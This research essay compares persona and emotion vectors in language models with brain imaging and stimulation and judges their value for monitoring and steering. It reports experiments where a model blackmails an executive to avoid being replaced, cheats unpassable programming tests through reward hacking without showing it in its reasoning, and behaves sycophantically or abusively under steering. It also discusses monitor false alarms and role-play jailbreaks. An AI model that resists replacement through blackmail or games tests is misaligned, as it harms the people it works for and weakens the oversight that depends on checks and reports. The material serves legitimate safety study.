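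The model's judgements clearly contain information about emotion that also affects brain activity. But the 30 numbers come from the model's choices, so they are not persona vectors or emotion vectors, and they do not show how its activations represent emotion. Human questionnaire ratings also predict brain activity, so prediction alone does not show that the model works like a brain. *我国科学家揭示大模型可自发形成类人“情绪地图”* ("Chinese scientists show that large models can spontaneously form a human-like 'emotion map'"; 陆 [Lu Chengkuan], 2026) reports He's view that the model's way of abstracting emotions is biologically plausible. That view goes further than the prediction result, which shows shared information but not a shared mechanism.

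### Consistent vectors and variable emotions

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, see the consistency of the emotion vectors as a reason for doubt. In people, the same emotion produces different patterns of brain activity in different individuals and situations, because the brain constructs the emotion each time from an evaluation of the circumstances. To them, a fear vector that stays the same across contexts looks more like a learned concept of fear than a flexible emotional process.

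The contrast between consistent emotion vectors in the model and varied brain activity in people is less clear than it appears, because some of the consistency comes from the method. Averaging 1,200 stories produces one vector for fear however much the activations differ from story to story. Decoding studies also produce one pattern per emotion from varied brain activity. A fair comparison would measure how much individual instances of an emotion vary in the model and in people. The emotion vectors work on new situations, so the instances must share something, but the same is true of brain patterns that classify new scans.

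Sofroniew and colleagues can accept much of the criticism, since they claim only that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence its behaviour. Goldenberg and Gross likewise say that the vectors may be "abstract semantic representations of emotional concepts". The two sides disagree mainly about whether the influence on behaviour justifies the term "functional emotions".

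Goldenberg and Gross think a direction in a model does not resemble a brain area, because an emotion reorganises how someone thinks. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and prepares the body to act. They do not think an emotion requires a body or conscious feeling, and they would count a group's fear as an emotion if it changed what the group attended to and how quickly it decided. They argue that emotion vectors in a language model affect the output as any other feature of the context does, while the structure of the computation stays fixed.

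A model's processing can vary even though its structure is fixed. How strongly the model draws on each earlier token depends on the activations, and it can reason for more or less time before it answers. Emotion vectors could change either of these, and Goldenberg and Gross offer no measurements showing that they don't.

One study that Williams reviews suggests that a related vector can change how a model reasons. Han and colleagues trained a small model to navigate a maze with good and bad tiles, and extracted a vector for reaching the bad ones. Adding it while the model solved mathematics problems caused loops of self-doubt, in which the model kept interrupting and correcting itself, and lowered its stated confidence in its answers. The vector had the same effects on models without the maze training. This changed the models' reasoning, not just their emotional tone, but the researchers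 caused it by steering, so it may not happen in normal use.

### What researchers have yet to test

Williams asks what a state would have to do to function as a pleasant or unpleasant one, whether or not the model feels anything. The emotion vectors meet the basic conditions. They distinguish good from bad, vary in strength, come and go, and respond systematically to situations. A model's judgements about someone else's feelings could meet these conditions too, so Williams looks for more specific effects.

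Animals seek more of what gives them pleasure and less of what causes them pain. Sofroniew and colleagues steered with vectors for single emotions, but never along the valence direction. In their blackmail experiment, both the "happy" and the "sad" vector made blackmail less likely, so valence alone does not explain the behaviour. Ren and colleagues came closer to testing for this kind of seeking and avoidance by giving models a way to end a conversation. Models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they rated as making them less happy, but the link was much stronger in some models than in others. Models may also have ended conversations because they judged them inappropriate. None of the three studies Williams focuses on tested whether a model would act to change its own internal state, as a person does by taking a painkiller.

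A person's pain is also their own, whereas the emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found in a model are not tied to one character. The model represented the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, but it used the same representations whether the speaker was the user, the assistant or a fictional character. Williams takes this as a sign that the vectors may be closer to beliefs about a character's emotions than to emotions of the model's own. This evidence is not decisive, because people probably also use some of the same brain mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's.

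Emotions and moods also bias attention, memory and judgement, and Williams found no test of this in the three studies. Animal researchers test for biased judgement by teaching an animal that one signal leads to a reward and another to a punishment, then presenting a signal halfway between the two. Animals in a bad state are more likely to treat it as the signal for punishment. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model by steering it with an emotion vector and giving it ambiguous situations unrelated to the emotion.

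## What the comparison suggests for monitoring and steering character

If persona vectors worked like dedicated brain areas, developers could monitor them to predict what a model will do and adjust them to improve its character. This assumes that an active vector indicates the trait, that changing the vector changes the trait, and that the change has little other effect. Each assumption needs its own test, because a vector could reliably indicate sycophancy and still be a poor tool for reducing it.

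### Reading a trait before the reply

To test whether an active vector indicates a trait, Anthropic wrote system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, some discouraging the trait and others encouraging it. Combined with various user questions, these prompts produced replies that showed the trait to different degrees. The "evil" vector tended to be active before the model gave an evil reply, and the sycophancy and hallucination vectors also tended to be active before replies that showed those traits. However, many of the prompts openly asked for the trait, so a person reading them could have made much the same prediction.

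Anthropic's work on training data is a harder test because the researchers tried to predict how a dataset would change a model before training. According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, they took the model's activations for the dataset's answers and subtracted its activations for its own answers to the same prompts. They then measured how closely the difference matched the persona vector. If the dataset's answers are more flattering than the model's own, the difference should point towards sycophancy, and training will probably push the model in that direction.

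The method worked well on datasets that Anthropic built to cause bad traits, including a set of wrong answers to maths problems, which made models more evil and sycophantic. Anthropic then tried it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. Training on the samples that scored highest for a trait strengthened it compared with training on random samples, while training on the lowest-scoring samples usually weakened it.

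The pattern held even after another language model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the samples it missed were not obviously a problem to people either. For example, requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination. This is good evidence that the vectors contain information that is hard to get from reading the text. But the evidence concerns the average effect of many samples, where individual errors can cancel out, whereas a monitor has to judge one reply at a time.

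### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is sycophantic, and an alarm based on the sycophancy vector catches 90% of those but also goes off for 2% of the rest. In 100,000 replies, the alarm would catch 90 of the 100 sycophantic ones and also go off for 1,998 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, or about 4%, would be correct. Concluding from an active amygdala that someone is afraid has the same problem.

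The invented alarm would still be useful for choosing which replies to check. A reviewer who read only the flagged replies would read about 2% of the total and find 90% of the sycophantic ones. But if every flagged reply were blocked automatically, 96% of the blocked replies would be harmless. For half of the flagged replies to be sycophantic, the alarm could flag only about 0.09% of the harmless ones.

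The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common the trait is. If 1 reply in 10 were sycophantic, perhaps because training had gone wrong, 83% of alarms from the same detector would be correct. The detector is therefore more useful for examining a model suspected of having the trait than for monitoring one that rarely shows it.

Sofroniew and colleagues propose using emotion vectors as an early warning of misbehaviour. They point out that a "desperate" reaction can occur in many situations, so monitoring one vector might work better than checking for a list of specific bad behaviours. The same generality could cause false alarms. In one of their tests, the "desperate" vector became active when the model read an email from an executive begging a colleague to keep quiet about his affair. A monitor would have to distinguish the executive's desperation from desperation in the model's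 own role.

### Steering and brain stimulation

Steering is stronger evidence than a reading because it changes the activity, so its closest counterpart in neuroscience is electrical brain stimulation rather than imaging.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation*, reviewed the records of 500 people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes had about 10,000 contacts in total. Stimulating 85 of these contacts, in 29 patients, caused emotions unrelated to seizures: happiness at 37, fear at 35, depression at seven and anxiety at six.

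Stimulation can therefore cause emotions, but the results give little support to the idea that each emotion has its own brain region. Only one of the electrode contacts that caused fear was in the amygdala, although this partly depends on where doctors had placed the electrodes. Stimulating the left hippocampus caused fear in three patients, happiness in a fourth and depression in a fifth. Liu and colleagues think the emotions may largely come from changes in local networks.

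Stimulation can also affect longer-lasting moods. *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation* (Sabolek, Uttner and colleagues, 2009) describes a man with Parkinson's disease who repeatedly felt severe fear during test stimulation. After the operation he developed treatment-resistant depression, which disappeared abruptly when his doctors switched the stimulator to a different contact. This is a single case, but it is hard to explain unless the stimulation affected his mood.

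Even stimulation studies need a control. *A longitudinal study on deep brain stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle* followed six people with treatment-resistant depression. Their depression scores fell by 28% in the four weeks after surgery, before anyone switched on the stimulator, and by a further 20% in the first week of stimulation. Without the measurement between surgery and stimulation, researchers would have attributed the whole improvement to stimulation.

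Sofroniew and colleagues had an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 play Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical size of an activation raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect: adding it lowered the rate to 0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%. The released model rarely blackmails anyone in this test.

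To study reward hacking, which means passing a test by cheating, the researchers gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" vector at 10% of the typical activation size, and about 70% of the time when they added it at the same strength. These opposite effects make it unlikely that steering caused the cheating merely by disrupting the model.

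In one of these tasks, the model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. With "desperate" added, it wrote methodical reasoning with no sign of emotion, then cheated with a formula that works only for evenly spaced numbers. With "calm" subtracted, it also cheated, but it wrote in capitals and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. Someone who monitored only the text could easily miss the first case.

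This is a good reason to look inside the model, but it does not show how well a monitor would work. The researchers had added the "desperate" vector, so the reading was bound to be high. In one transcript without steering, the reading rose as the model kept failing the tests and fell after its cheat passed them. Estimating how many alarms would be right also requires knowing how often the reading rises and the model then stays honest.

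The effect of an emotion vector is also hard to predict from its name. Adding a little of the "angry" vector made blackmail more common, but adding a lot made it less common, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Subtracting the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common, and the model became more confident and expressed fewer moral reservations.

### Tests on other models and data

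Steering often works on average but fails on many individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama 2 7B, an older and fairly small model, with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

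They found that steering is more reliable when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions, plausibly because their average then represents them well. When the differences scatter, the average may suit few of them. In a longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture a behaviour. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the most common type of failure involved prompts whose activations already pointed against the steering direction.

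Quite different vectors can also have similar effects. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two larger models with vectors for critical roles such as a sceptic and a judge. The models chose between two answers to philosophical questions after the user had stated an opinion. The role vectors reduced the preference for the user's answer 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B, even though they were almost at right angles to that vector. If nearly unrelated directions can reduce the same trait, a successful steering experiment does not show that researchers have found the only place where the model represents it.

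Kelkar and colleagues also tried random vectors as a control, much like the weeks with the stimulator off. These hardly affected Gemma, but they reduced sycophancy in Qwen by a varying amount, so part of steering's effect in Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any direction. A role's name was also not a reliable guide to the effect of steering towards it. Steering towards "scientist" reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen steering away from it did.

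Some vectors fail to separate the traits they are named after. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), which tested OLMo and Qwen, persona vectors for two competing frameworks moved the scores for both in the same direction or moved neither. Written instructions did favour the intended framework. Steering barely affected factual accuracy or coherence, but no version met the standard of usefulness the researchers had set in advance.

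The same vector may work on one set of questions and not on another. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors worked consistently on only one dataset, and vectors made from any of the datasets worked there. The results depended more on which dataset the vectors were applied to than on which one they were made from.

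The audit *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* counts a trait as steerable if the model shows it only weakly at first and steering clearly strengthens it. In Qwen3-8B, 28 of 53 traits were steerable, compared with only 18 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b, which refused to produce the examples needed for "evil". Most of the other traits were already strong without steering, including all nine related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness. A small steering effect therefore often means that the trait had little room to grow, not that the vector is wrong.

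These results support a modest version of the claim that changing a vector changes the trait. The effect can be large, as it was in Claude, but a developer would have to check it for each trait, model and type of question. Many of the failures come from small models or multiple-choice tests, so they may not predict how often steering would fail in ordinary conversations with a leading model.

### What else changes

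The assumption that steering changes little besides the target trait is weakest when developers subtract a vector from a finished model. Anthropic first trained models on data that gave them bad traits, then subtracted the persona vectors for those traits while the models generated text. This reduced the traits but also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

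Preventative steering, which adds the unwanted vector during training, caused less damage. Training adjusts a model until its answers match the data, and if the data is sycophantic, the model can match it by becoming more sycophantic. Adding the sycophancy vector supplies that change from outside, so the model itself doesn't have to change as much. Developers stop adding the vector once training is over. Anthropic reports that this limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU, although a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether a model has become colder or less willing to disagree.

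Adding the "loving" emotion vector made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting it made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. Without steering, Claude politely disagreed with a user who claimed that their paintings predicted disasters. With "loving" added, it encouraged the belief, and with "loving" subtracted, it disagreed more bluntly. With "calm" subtracted, it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately. A developer who measured only sycophancy could miss the harshness and conclude that the model had become more honest.

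The 2026 audit also tested combinations of vectors, using all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. Some pairs of steerable traits weakened each other when researchers added both vectors at full strength. This never happened in pairs that included a trait the model already showed strongly.

Changing a model's activations only when they leave their normal range is gentler than steering all the time. Lu and colleagues call this activation capping. For a vector v of length 1 and a chosen minimum reading τ, the rule is:

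a′ = a − v × min(a·v − τ, 0)

If the minimum is 5 and the reading is 3, the rule adds 2v and brings the reading up to 5. If the reading is 7, the rule adds nothing. Lu and colleagues used this capping rule to keep two models close to their usual assistant character. When users tried to get harmful answers by assigning the model a role, capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%, without an overall loss on four tests of ability. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

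### Whether one vector can stand for character

The vector Lu and colleagues capped, the "Assistant Axis", is the difference between a model's average activation as its usual self and its average activation in other roles. It comes closer than any single trait vector to representing character as a whole. Roles such as evaluator and consultant are near the assistant's end, and roles such as ghost and hermit are near the other end.

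The axis measures how far a model is from its usual character, but not which character it has taken on. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. Across many roles, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 directions to capture 70% of the variation among roles, depending on the model. They think treating the assistant's character as a single direction is probably a mistake.

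Character is also supposed to last. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applies Aristotle's distinction between passing emotions and a *hexis*, a settled disposition to respond in certain ways. If two people return a lost wallet, one gladly and the other after fighting the temptation to keep it, only the first has the virtue. Good behaviour in a test therefore does not show the disposition behind it.

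Zare argues that a system can have character only if something is at stake for the system itself, its history shapes its later responses, and it has a sense of self that connects this history to lasting values. Zare thinks current language models lack these, and the ease of steering them suggests that a persona is a setting that can be changed rather than a commitment the model holds.

Ease of steering is weak evidence for that conclusion, since doctors ended a man's depression by switching to another electrode contact, and the depression had still been his own. Zare's three conditions are also demanding, and the paper acknowledges that it argues they are necessary but doesn't demonstrate it. A developer might reasonably settle for less, such as a model that stays honest under pressure whether or not anything is at stake for it.

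Even by that lower standard, the models Lu and colleagues studied were unstable. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing tasks but drifted away when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on their previous position, which made them more sensitive to a single message than a settled disposition should be.

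Zare proposes that researchers push a model away from its usual state for some time, stop, and see whether it returns to that state in situations that give no cues about how to behave. They would compare it with a model that behaves equally well in ordinary tests but has only received instructions to do so.

One of Lu and colleagues' conversations comes close to this. Qwen 3 32B, playing a broker who helped with insider trading, moved back towards the assistant persona after several ordinary requests for explanations. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. But ordinary requests evoke the assistant persona, so the return may show only that the model responded to a familiar cue. Even a return without any cue would not prove good character, because a cruel disposition can be as stable as a kind one.
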